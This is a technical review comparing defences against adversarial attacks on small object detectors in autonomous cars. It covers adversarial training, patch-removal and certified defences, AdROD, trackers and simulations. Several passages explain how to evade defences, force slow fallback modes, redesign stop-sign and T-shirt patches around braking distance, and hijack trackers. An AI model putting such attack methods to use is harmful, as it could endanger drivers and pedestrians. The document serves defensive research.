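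Starting from a robust classifier is another option, but the evidence conflicts. Chen and colleagues found that a backbone lost most of its extra robustness to corruption when they trained it further for detection. But Li, Chen and Hu made detectors much more resistant to attacks by starting from adversarially trained backbones. The two groups used different backbones and measured different kinds of robustness, so both results may be right.

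### Training on a mixture of strong attacks

Winter and colleagues looked for the best set of attacked images to train on. Their benchmark covers seven detectors, none of them a tiny or nano model: YOLOv3, YOLOX-l, FCOS, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, DETR and DINO. They tried adversarial training only on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

They took a YOLOv3 pretrained on COCO and trained it further on attacked images from PASCAL VOC. Two of the attacks, CAA and EBAD, mainly make the detector mislabel objects. A third, OSFD, distorts the features inside the network and causes errors of every kind. In the table of mAP scores, 30 and 50 are the attacks' strength settings in pixel levels. EBAD uses this setting to limit the total change, while CAA uses it to limit each step.

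| Images used for further training | Clean | CAA, 30 | EBAD, 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA, 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| EBAD, 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD, 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on one attack gave incomplete protection against the others. The network trained on EBAD scored 66.0 against EBAD but only 49.4 against OSFD. A network trained on a mixture of attacks did almost as well against each attack as the network trained on that attack alone, but it lost 2.8 points of accuracy on clean images. Winter and colleagues conclude that the best training set combines strong attacks with different goals.

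Adding clean images to the training set reduced robustness far more than it improved clean accuracy. When only a quarter of the images carried the CAA attack, the network regained about 2 points of clean accuracy, but its score against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

These scores probably overstate the protection because, as in the tests by Canady and colleagues, the attacks do not seem to have targeted the retrained network. The network trained on OSFD scored slightly higher against a weaker version of CAA (73.9) than on clean images (73.5), and an attack designed for that network is unlikely to have raised its score.

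The same training recipe also seems unlikely to suit a small detector. The strongest EBAD images changed pixels by up to 50 levels, but D0 lost clean accuracy when Chen and colleagues raised the pixel change allowed in training from just 1 level to 2. YOLOv3-tiny also has far fewer parameters than the full YOLOv3, so it has less capacity to learn from such images.

Replacing a YOLO model with a transformer is another possible defence that needs no extra step in the car, but it may not work with every transformer. OSFD images prepared on YOLOv3 cut YOLOX-l's mAP by 84% but DINO's by only 27%, from which Winter and colleagues concluded that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer-based detectors. However, the same images cut the mAP of DETR, an older transformer detector, by 90%, and that of a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone by 86%.

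DINO's resistance may come from its large backbone or its training. It was the most accurate of the seven detectors even without an attack. An attacker can also do more damage by choosing a better surrogate model. Images prepared on the Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone cut DINO's mAP by 40%. The benchmark doesn't show that a transformer small enough for a car would resist attacks as well as DINO does.

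### Cleaning the image and masking the patch

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, compared several defences on one lightweight detector, the small version of YOLOv5. Four of them change the image before detection:

- Local gradient smoothing (LGS) weakens areas where colours change abruptly, as they do in many patches.
- Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a second network to find patches and remove them.
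- JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include part of the attack.
- ObjectSeeker covers different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector each time, so that at least one cover should hide the whole patch.

The table shows the total time per image as a multiple of the undefended detector's time, the mAP on clean COCO images at an IoU of 0.5, and the attack success rate for four patches added by software. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly. The adversarial training used patches on stop signs only.

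| Defence | Time | Clean mAP | Stop sign | Person | Traffic light | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 56.2 | 72.8% | 58.7% | 72.9% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training | 1 | 53.9 | 19.0% | 64.6% | 48.3% | 61.4% |
| LGS | 1.1 | 47.2 | 52.1% | 29.8% | 35.1% | 64.8% |
| SAC | 5.6 | 55.8 | 72.8% | 12.4% | 13.1% | 64.4% |
| JPEG | 6.7 | 53.7 | 75.1% | 56.7% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 55.7 | 65.1% | 33.6% | 51.2% | 91.3% |

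Adversarial training worked very well on stop signs and did not slow the detector, but people became slightly easier to hide from it. A manufacturer would have to train on attacks against every important class, and a small network may not have the capacity for that.

LGS is the only input-cleaning method here that adds almost no processing time, but it lowered clean mAP by 9 points. SAC hardly affected clean accuracy and worked well against square, noisy patches, but it did nothing against the stop-sign patch, which has an irregular shape and looks more natural. JPEG compression was slow because the CPU encoded the images. A faster encoder would shorten the delay, but the compression would still fail to stop the patches.

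The undefended detector takes about 15 ms per image on a Jetson AGX Xavier. If the ratios in the table hold on that chip, SAC would take 84 ms and ObjectSeeker 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 40 m.

ObjectSeeker is slow because it is a certified defence. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) report that it lowers performance on unattacked images by only about 1% and can guarantee the detection of two to six times as many objects as earlier certified methods. The guarantee holds for any pattern the attacker prints, even one designed with full knowledge of the defence. But it covers only objects for which the proof succeeds, and only patches within the assumed limits.

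This is why ObjectSeeker's proof can be valid even though the defense fails on every car that the undefended detector misses. When a patch lies on the object, a cover large enough to hide the patch may also hide most of the object. If too little of the object remains visible to detect, the guarantee does not cover it.

Certified defences against faint noise also exist. Winter and colleagues describe one that uses median smoothing, which combines the detector's results for many randomly altered copies of the image. Each copy needs its own run of the detector, so this method also requires extra computation.

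Defences without a proof of robustness often fail once the attacker takes them into account. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 of them against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images, and found that attacks designed around a defence could largely bypass it. Defences that used randomness, complex models or properties common to all patches resisted these attacks better. The paper also found that a defence's accuracy in locating patches was a poor guide to its value, and that how well the detector found the attacked object was a better one.

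The choice of detector can matter as much as the choice of defence. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) rated several defences from 0 to 1 on how well they recognised attacks. SAC scored 0.996 with YOLOv8 and 0.000 with YOLOR, another YOLO model, although the YOLOR score is based on only 75 attacked images. The paper's own method, which adds randomly chosen defensive patches to the image, scored between 0.71 and 0.97 with the same two detectors. A good result on a full-size detector therefore doesn't guarantee that a defence will work on a nano model.

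### AdROD: a new set of detectors for every frame

Every attack on a fixed detector benefits from the network staying the same. Wu and colleagues' own defence, AdROD, keeps changing the network. It uses random numbers to produce slightly different versions of a trained YOLOv5-small, so an attacker can't know which versions will process the next frame.

A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns the random numbers into new weights. An ordinary hypernetwork for YOLOv5-small would need 635 million parameters, far more than the detector itself. AdROD instead keeps each layer's original weights $\Theta$ and adds a small correction:

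$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

If $\Theta$ is a $b \times a$ matrix, then $B$ is $b \times 4$ and $A$ is $4 \times a$. For a 256 × 512 layer, the hypernetwork produces 4 × (256 + 512) = 3,072 numbers instead of 131,072, which reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters.

AdROD also shuffles the pixels within each 4-by-4 block of the image, in an order that depends on the same random numbers, so each version of the detector receives a different image. The generated detectors learn to detect objects in these shuffled images during training, but the shuffling scrambles a patch made for normal images.

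Varying the weights and shuffling are both necessary. In a test with patches on stop signs, the attack succeeded 61% of the time when only the weights varied and 50% of the time with shuffling alone. Combining them reduced this to 19.5%. But accepting every box from ten such detectors let in many false detections, and clean mAP fell from 56.2 to 42.4.

AdROD-I, the always-on mode, recovers most of this loss by using differences among the ten detectors' objectness scores. A patch rarely fools all ten equally, so their scores for an attacked object vary widely, while their scores for ordinary false detections tend to be similar. AdROD-I keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, plus up to ten lower-confidence boxes whose scores vary most across the detectors. It then adds the boxes that the original YOLOv5-small finds in the unshuffled image.

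This raised clean mAP to 54.1, about 2 points below the undefended detector. The four patches in the table had attack success rates against AdROD-I of 19.5% for the stop sign, 8.8% for the person, 20.2% for the traffic light and 24.7% for the car. No other defence in the comparison did well against all four. AdROD needed no attacked images for training.

The defended detector takes 13.1 times as long to run as the undefended one. On the Xavier, throughput fell from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second, or one result every 185 ms. Detection alone therefore exceeds the 100 ms target of Lin and colleagues.

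Wu and colleagues tested AdROD-I against an attacker who knows the whole system except the random numbers. The attacker generated sample detectors and prepared a patch to fool them all. The highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for a patch made without this knowledge. Patches also designed to make the sample detectors agree were less successful.

This is better evidence than most defences have, but a stronger attack may exist. When the attacker used ten sample detectors, the resulting patches fooled even the undefended YOLOv5-small in only 22–33% of images, down from 73%. The attacker had apparently failed to find a good patch, so the low success rate against AdROD-I partly reflects a weak attack.

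AdROD-I worked better on one set of real recordings than on software-made images, and worse on another. In recordings of a stop sign with a printed patch on a private road, it reduced attack success to 2.5%. In a separate vehicle security challenge, where the camera had a wider view and the sign looked smaller, it reduced attack success from 72–76% to 22–31%.

### Defences that switch on when needed

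AdROD-II, the second mode, saves time by running only the ordinary detector and a simple tracker until an object suddenly disappears. An object that drives away shrinks gradually, and one that passes behind a truck usually disappears gradually too, so a sign that is large and close in one frame and missing from the next three is suspicious. When this happens, AdROD-II generates detectors one at a time until it finds the missing object again.

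Without an attack, this defense took 1.03 times as long as the undefended detector. During an attack, it took 5.1 times as long on average, or about 72 ms per frame on the Xavier. Attack success was 5.8% on the private road and about 34% in the security challenge, slightly worse than for AdROD-I. Wu and colleagues could not measure clean mAP on COCO because the tracker needs video.

They consider 72 ms fast enough because it is below 100 ms. But Lin and colleagues applied their target to the entire driving system and to almost the slowest frames, not the average ones. For $k$ generated detectors, AdROD-II's running time relative to the undefended detector is

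$$1.21k + 1.03$$

With all ten, this is 13.1, or about 196 ms on the Xavier. The defence is slowest when the attack is hardest to undo.

An attacker can also evade the trigger, because AdROD-II can only flag the disappearance of an object it has already detected. On the private road, the printed patch had no effect beyond 12 m, so the tracker had already located the sign before the patch began to work. A larger patch that works from the moment the sign comes into view would never set off the trigger. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest running the full defence at regular intervals as well.

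Forcing the switch may be even easier. An attacker could show a stop sign on a roadside screen and then turn the screen off. The tracker would register a sudden disappearance, and AdROD-II would run all ten detectors on successive frames to look for the missing sign. After repeated failures it stops searching and issues a warning, but by then the car has processed several frames slowly. A patch that defeats all ten detectors would have the same effect and would leave the car with its ordinary detector again.

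Wu and colleagues tested their informed attacker only against AdROD-I, so AdROD-II's resistance to these tricks is unknown. In their driving simulations with patched stop signs, neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II occasionally missed one because the car passed the sign before the tracker had seen enough of it. AdROD-II missed more stops when the detector ran only 5–10 times a second.

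*ARES* (Park, Baek and Lee, 2025) uses the same principle with a certified defence. The car normally runs a fast, unprotected detector. When the system detects an attack, it switches to a slow detector that is provably robust to patches. *ARES* reports processing up to 8.9 times as many frames per second as the baseline.

ARES also includes a scheduler, which decides when each program may use the processor, and a method for checking in advance whether all programs will meet their deadlines. Without these, a sudden switch to a slow detector could delay a car's planner or brakes. In tests with randomly generated workloads, 41–63% more workloads passed this check than with the baseline.

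The proof applies only after the system switches to the robust detector. If an attacker hides a pedestrian without setting off the alarm, that detector never runs. The system is therefore only as robust as its attack detection, which has no such proof.

An attacker who forces switches to the robust detector can erase the speed gain. If a share $q$ of frames needs the robust detector, and that detector takes $R$ times as long as the fast one, the average time per frame is $(1-q) + qR$ times that of the fast detector. With a robust detector as slow as ObjectSeeker, $R$ is 96.6. Switching on 1% of frames would then nearly double the average time, and switching on 10% would make it more than ten times as long. The scheduler can keep other programs on time but can't make the robust detector faster.

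### Quantised, pruned and distilled detectors

Engineers often compress a detector before installing it in a car. They may prune it, distil it from a larger one, or quantise it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. A defence has to keep working after this step, but neither Winter and colleagues' benchmark nor AdROD includes a detector compressed in any of these ways.

Compression can make a detector less accurate even without an attack. One standard 8-bit conversion lowered the score of TIER IV's detector by 11 mAP points and left it unable to recognise distant objects. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, by contrast, converting models with Nvidia's TensorRT software made them much faster without lowering precision. Because the result depends on the method, engineers should measure robustness again after conversion.

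Quantisation can also make an attack fail without making the detector more robust. Rounding turns a smooth function into a series of small steps, each with zero gradient, so FGSM and PGD get no useful direction. An attacker can avoid this problem by preparing the attack on the unquantised network. The two networks give nearly the same output for most images, so the attack should usually transfer.

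The best evidence that a pruned network can be defended is still the tiny digit classifier that Ye and colleagues made robust by pruning a larger one during adversarial training. The same method might work for detectors, but an experiment on digits can't show this.

### A defended small detector or a larger one?

Suppose a small detector takes 10 ms per image and a defence adds 30 ms. To find out whether the defence is worthwhile, engineers should compare the defended detector with a larger undefended one that also takes 40 ms. Wu and colleagues compared AdROD with the undefended YOLOv5-small and with other defences, but not with a larger detector of equal latency.

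Switching to a larger detector can add less latency than defending a small one. On Schoof and colleagues' desktop GPU, YOLOv5 took 9.8 ms per image in the nano version and 17.7 ms in the large one. A defence that added three times the nano model's latency would bring its total to 39 ms on that GPU, more than twice the large model's time. There are also intermediate sizes. YOLO11, for example, comes in five versions with 2.6 to 57.0 million parameters (*When Bigger is Worse*, 2026).

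Pham and colleagues' results for YOLOv8 show how much a defence would have to achieve. The table uses their scores for clean COCO images and for images with adversarial noise generated using Faster R-CNN. It assumes that the nano model takes 10 ms and the extra-large one 40 ms on the same chip. The last row gives the least that a defence must deliver for the nano model to match the extra-large one under attack.

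| Detector | Time | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, undefended | 10 ms | 25.0 | 3.9 |
| Extra-large, undefended | 40 ms | 40.0 | 14.0 |
| Nano, defended | 40 ms | at most about 25 | 14.0 |

Against this kind of attack, the defence would have to raise the nano model's retained accuracy from about 16% to 56% just to match the larger detector, and the car would still have a much worse detector in normal driving.

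With full access to the models, however, Pham and colleagues reduced both to less than 0.1 mAP, so the extra size gave no protection. Against such an attacker, even a moderately effective defence is better than a larger model, provided that it still works when the attacker knows about it.

Against printed patches, too, adding a defence seems to work better than using a larger network, but it is much slower. In Cao and colleagues' tests, patches prepared on other detectors hid a pedestrian from YOLOv3-tiny in 67% of images and from the full YOLOv3 in 54%. The full network takes roughly three to six times as long as the tiny one. AdROD-I takes 13 times as long as its base detector but reduced the success rate of a stop-sign patch from 73% to 19.5%. The patches and objects differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

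A smaller AdROD ensemble would fit the 40 ms budget. AdROD-I takes $(1.148K + 1.63)$ times as long as the undefended detector, where $K$ is the number of generated detectors, so with $K = 2$ a 10 ms detector would take 39 ms. Wu and colleagues tried pairs on a Faster R-CNN with a light MobileNet backbone, and attack success fell from 63.5% to 9.0% and mAP from 25.2 to 22.3. On YOLOv5-small, protection improved as the ensemble grew to about ten detectors, so a pair would probably protect it less well than the published figures suggest.

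The larger detector can be adversarially trained too, which adds no inference time in the car and seems to reduce clean accuracy less in larger networks. A small detector with a 30 ms defence should therefore also have to beat a larger, adversarially trained detector that uses the full 40 ms for a single pass.

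## When does a fooled detector endanger the vehicle?

An attack that hides a stop sign or a pedestrian endangers the car only if it lasts until the car is too close to stop. One missed frame rarely matters, because the tracker keeps track of objects the detector recently found. In one set of simulations, published stop-sign attacks never made the car run the sign. On production cars, attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle. But attacks redesigned to account for braking distance caused violations in about 70% of simulated runs, and a published T-shirt pattern caused collisions with pedestrians even without a redesign.

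### How a tracker confirms and forgets objects

A tracker estimates each object's position and velocity, and this estimate is called a track. For each new frame, the tracker predicts where the object will be and corrects the track with any detected box that matches the prediction. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which weighs the prediction against the new measurement according to how noisy each is.

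Two tracker settings limit the effect of the detector's mistakes. The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ frames in a row, and deletes it only after $R$ frames in a row without a match. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended values of 0.2 and 2 seconds of video, or $H = 6$ and $R = 60$ at 30 frames per second. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists lower values of $H = 4$ and $R = 6$ for Baidu's Apollo, and $H = 3$ and $R = 5$ for Autoware.AI, an early version of Autoware.

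If the detector has found a pedestrian for a second and then misses one frame, the tracker moves the pedestrian's track forward at the last known velocity, and the planner still steers around the predicted position. With $R = 60$, an attack has to hide the pedestrian for 60 frames, or two seconds. Jia and colleagues concluded that this takes a success rate of more than 98% per frame. Even 98% may be too low, because if the frames were independent, an attack with that success rate would hide the pedestrian in all 60 frames only 30% of the time.

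Jia and colleagues found a quicker way to defeat the tracker. Their patch on the back of a car erases the car's box and creates a similar one slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the car's track and calculates a sideways velocity. After a few frames, the track has drifted so far that the real box no longer matches it. In 20 driving videos with YOLOv3 as the detector, attacking three consecutive frames worked nearly every time, while attacks that only erased the box worked at most 25% of the time.

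With the recommended settings, the real car is missing for only 0.2 seconds, until the tracker confirms it again, but the false track can last two seconds. A parked car that seems to swerve into the lane could therefore cause an emergency stop. Jia and colleagues changed the videos digitally, but a printed patch would have to produce the shifted box at the right moment.

### Does a faster detector get more chances?

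A faster detector might protect a car better because it processes more frames per second. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian in each frame with a probability of 0.9, independently of the other frames. The chance of at least one detection in $n$ frames is then $1 - 0.9^n$. Over one second, that is 65% at 10 frames per second and 96% at 30.

One detection does not create a track, though. The table applies the same assumption to the trackers' rules.

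| Event | 10 frames per second | 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| At least one detection within a second | 65% | 96% |
| Three detections in a row within a second (Autoware.AI's rule) | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 seconds of unbroken detections within a second (recommended rule) | 8% | 0.002% |
| No detection in the next 2 seconds, which deletes an existing track | 12% | 0.2% |

A faster detector is much better at keeping an existing track. Whether it is better at starting one depends on the tracker. If $H$ stays at three frames, tripling the frame rate roughly triples the chance of starting a track, though the chance remains tiny. If $H$ grows with the frame rate, the tracker needs six detections in a row instead of two, and the faster detector is far less likely to start a track. A rule that accepted any three detections within a second would make better use of speed, raising the chance from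 7% with the slower detector to 59% with the faster one, but it would also accept more false objects.

The assumption of independent frames is the bigger problem. A car at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre between frames at 30 frames per second, so a sign 20 m away looks only about 2% larger in the next frame. The detector receives nearly the same picture and will usually make the same mistake. In the extreme case, a patch hides the pedestrian in every frame of 90% of encounters and in no frame of the other 10%. The chance of detecting the pedestrian is then 10% at any frame rate.

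Real attacks fall in between, because vibration, shadows and changing distance make some frames differ from others. The gain from extra frames is therefore smaller than in the first row of the table, and most of it comes from frames taken at noticeably different distances.

### Other sensors and the last chance to brake

A car may also carry radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Combining their data with the camera's is called sensor fusion, and its effect on an attack depends on how many sensors must detect an object before the software accepts it. If one is enough, an attacker has to hide a pedestrian from all of them, but a false object in the camera image alone can make the car brake. If two are required, false objects do less harm, but pedestrians are easier to hide.

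Wang and colleagues suggest checking the camera's pedestrian detections against lidar. They do not consider this a fundamental defence and cite an attack that hid objects from both sensors. Lidar also can't detect whether a traffic light is red.

If the object still goes missing, the planner won't stop for it. This matters only while the car is farther from the object than its minimum braking distance, which under hard braking at 6 m/s² is about 10 m at 40 km/h, 15 m at 48 km/h and 20 m at 56 km/h. Any closer, the car can't stop in time even if the detector finds the object.

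### Stop signs and pedestrians in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks still work after all these steps. They printed the attacked signs, filmed them by a road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found them in each stretch of road. A driving simulator then randomly dropped detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner, and speed control from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system.

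The attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames on average, yet the car never ran a stop sign at 40, 48 or 56 km/h. The table shows why for YOLOv5, giving the share of frames in which the detector found the sign.

| Distance | Clean sign | Published attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
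| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

The published attack worked well only when the sign was far away. By the time the car had to brake, the tracker had a confirmed track of the sign.

The 71.2% average also overstates the attack's strength. It is for YOLOv2, which detected no clean signs beyond 20 m, and it counts misses at those distances as successes for the attack. By the same calculation, YOLOv2 missed 66% of clean signs. The attack added only about 5 points, so its failure to affect the car is less surprising.

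Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's motion. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. A car at speed $v$ with a camera taking $\eta$ frames per second records this many frames per pixel of sign width:

$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

The camera therefore records about four times as many frames in which the sign is near 20 pixels wide as frames in which it is near 40. Earlier attackers had trained their patterns on all sizes equally. The new patterns were trained on sizes in the proportions the camera records, excluding distances at which the car could no longer stop or the detector could not yet see the sign.

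The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 80% of runs at 48 km/h and in all runs at 56 km/h. At 40 km/h, it caused them in only 10% of runs, even after a further change to the pattern. A faster car has to start braking further from the sign, where the sign appears small and is easier to hide.

The published attacks also failed partly because the vehicle braked hard. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s² at 56 km/h, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's.

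Attacks on pedestrian detection were more dangerous than attacks on stop sign detection. A published T-shirt pattern, applied digitally, caused collisions in 47% of runs on average across three YOLO versions and three speeds. The redesign raised this to 82%. With YOLOv5, the original pattern caused no collisions at 40 km/h but caused them in 60% of runs at 56 km/h.

These figures come from ten runs per setting, with attackers who had full access to the detector. The simulator treated frames within each stretch as independent, which probably understates the danger. If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames, the chance of six misses in a row is about 5% when frames are independent, but it would be 60% if a miss in one frame always meant a miss in the next five.

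An earlier simulation study, *SoK* (2022), also found that stop-sign attacks seldom affected the car. Two of the three attacks it tested never caused a violation, and the third did so only at 16 km/h.

### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial sign-recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found in a broader test that such success is rare. The researchers tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four car models built for 2023 and 2024. They prepared three published attacks using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, without knowledge of the cars' own detectors.

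Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations. Two of the 30 worked, both on the same car's stop-sign recognition, and each succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to other detectors.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason in how the cars store detected signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars stored the sign until they had passed its position, whereas a tracker deletes an object after a set time.

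To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed on every stretch of road long enough for the car to memorise it. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If the success rate is $f_j$ on stretch $j$ out of $m$, and the stretches are independent, the probabilities are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{false sign}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of success on each of five stretches, it will hide a sign on all five 3% of the time and create a false sign on at least one 97% of the time. The extra checks from a faster detector therefore help against hidden signs but can make false signs more likely.

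Memory can't explain every failed attack. The only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Attacks probably also failed because they transferred poorly to the manufacturers' unknown detectors. Maps didn't matter, because the signs stood temporarily on the roof of a car park, where no map would show them.

The cars also drove at only 8 km/h. A sign first visible at 50 m stays in view for 22 seconds at that speed but only three seconds at 56 km/h, so the slow test gave the cars about seven times as long to memorise it. Attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds. The researchers judged success by what the driver's display showed, so the test doesn't show how a car that brakes by itself would respond.

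More recent attacks use moving people and vehicles. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes pedestrians who wear patches on their T-shirts and can match the car's speed to keep the pattern in view. Some patches often made the model detect stop signs instead of pedestrians, yet the car did not stop. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle in front displays a patch and adjusts it as the victim car moves. This attack led the victim car to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes, but the physical test used a small model car.

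*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for more closed-loop tests on real hardware, in which the car's reaction changes what its camera sees next. An attack that fools the detector can still fail in such a test, but it can also become stronger as one wrong movement leads to another.

### False distances in openpilot

An attack can endanger a car without hiding any object from it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the network that openpilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. They changed only the part of each recorded video frame that showed that car.

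Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, made the car ahead seem 34.5 m further away on average when it was within 20 m. Between 20 and 80 m, the error was only 8–9 m, probably because a distant car gives the attacker fewer pixels to change. Random noise caused an average error of 0.3 m at close range.

An error of 34 m could easily change how a car drives. Suppose a car travels at 60 km/h and tries to stay 33 m behind the car ahead. If the true gap is 15 m and the network estimates it at 49 m, the car will speed up when it should brake. Chen and colleagues used recorded video, so they did not test whether openpilot's other checks would prevent this.

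They also attacked YOLOv8 on pictures of stop signs. Without a defence, it scored 72.7 mAP under FGSM, 89.0 under a sticker-like attack and 95.1 under Auto-PGD. Random noise did more damage than any of these attacks, lowering the score to 70.5. The attacks were probably poorly tuned or much fainter than the noise, so the figures are weak evidence of how YOLOv8 would withstand a strong attack.

The table compares the defences. Positive errors mean that the car ahead seems too far away, and negative ones that it seems too close.

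| Defence | Error within 20 m, Auto-PGD | Error at 60–80 m, Auto-PGD | Stop-sign mAP, FGSM | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | 72.7 | none |
| Median blur | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | 85.5 | about 20 ms |
| Fewer colour levels | 28.9 m | 0.9 m | 74.0 | about 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | 75.6 | about 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | 88.6 | none |
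| Restoring the image with a diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 97.8 | 1–2 s |

Random changes to the image corrected most of the error at close range but made distant cars seem more than 20 m too close, which could cause unnecessary braking. The diffusion model, a network that rebuilds a plausible clean image, worked well on both tasks but is far too slow for a moving car.

Adversarial training was the best compromise because it added no delay, but it had side effects. With random noise in the image, the retrained network underestimated distances of 60–80 m by 43 m on average. Adversarial training also lowered YOLOv8's mAP under two attacks, from 95.1 to 87.9 under Auto-PGD and from 89.0 to 82.0 under the sticker-like attack. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar features for altered versions of the same picture, brought only modest gains.

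### Sending images to a remote detector

A car with a weak chip could send its camera images to a larger detector on a remote computer. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) built such a system with a small robot car on an indoor-style track. The robot sent each image to a workstation, which detected objects, found the lane and returned steering and speed commands. The workstation ran the nano model YOLOv8n, so the experiment shows the risks of the connection but not the benefits of a larger network.

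A ten-step PGD attack with full access to the detector lowered precision from 0.73 to 0.22 and recall from 0.68 to 0.15. It changed each pixel by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10/255. FGSM, with the same limit on pixel changes, lowered precision to 0.38 and recall to 0.46. Running the detector on a more powerful remote computer did not protect it from either attack.

In a separate test, Al Islam and El-Wakeel disturbed the network connection without changing the images. The robot stopped at all three stop signs with an added delay of 100 ms and at none with 150 ms. At 250 ms, it left its lane and could not complete the lap. Collisions in Weng and Yun's car simulation also rose sharply at 150 ms, but the two systems differ so much that the match may be a coincidence.

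Lost data had a similar effect. When the connection lost 2% of its packets, the robot stopped only at the first sign. At 0.5%, the robot missed the third stop according to the paper's table, but stopped at all three according to its text. The connection resends lost packets, so delay probably caused much of the harm here too.

A larger remote detector is worthwhile only if its better accuracy outweighs the time needed to send the image and run the bigger network. A small detector in the car could take over when the connection is slow, but the experiment did not include one.

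Remote detection also lets an attacker alter images as they travel over the network. A recording of the robot's traffic contained recognisable image files, which suggests that the connection was not encrypted. Encryption would make changes in transit much harder, but it would not stop an attacker on the remote computer.

### Detector size and the distance of first detection

None of these experiments compares sizes within one detector family. The stop-sign simulations used YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which differ in design as well as size. The tracker attack used only YOLOv3, the remote system used only YOLOv8n, and the detectors in the production cars are unknown.

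The results for clean signs still suggest one way a detector's size could matter. YOLOv2 rarely found a sign more than 15 m away, and Wang and colleagues excluded it from their tests above 40 km/h because at those speeds the car ran even clean signs. A small detector with a coarse grid may also find distant objects late, so an attacker would have to hide them over a shorter stretch of road.

At 48 km/h, a car has to start braking about 15 m before the stop line. If a small detector first finds the stop sign at 20 m and runs at 30 frames per second, it processes 11 frames before that point. A larger detector that first finds the sign at 35 m processes 15 frames, even at only 10 frames per second. Those frames also cover 20 m of road instead of 5 m, so they differ more and an adversarial patch is less likely to fool the detector in all of them.
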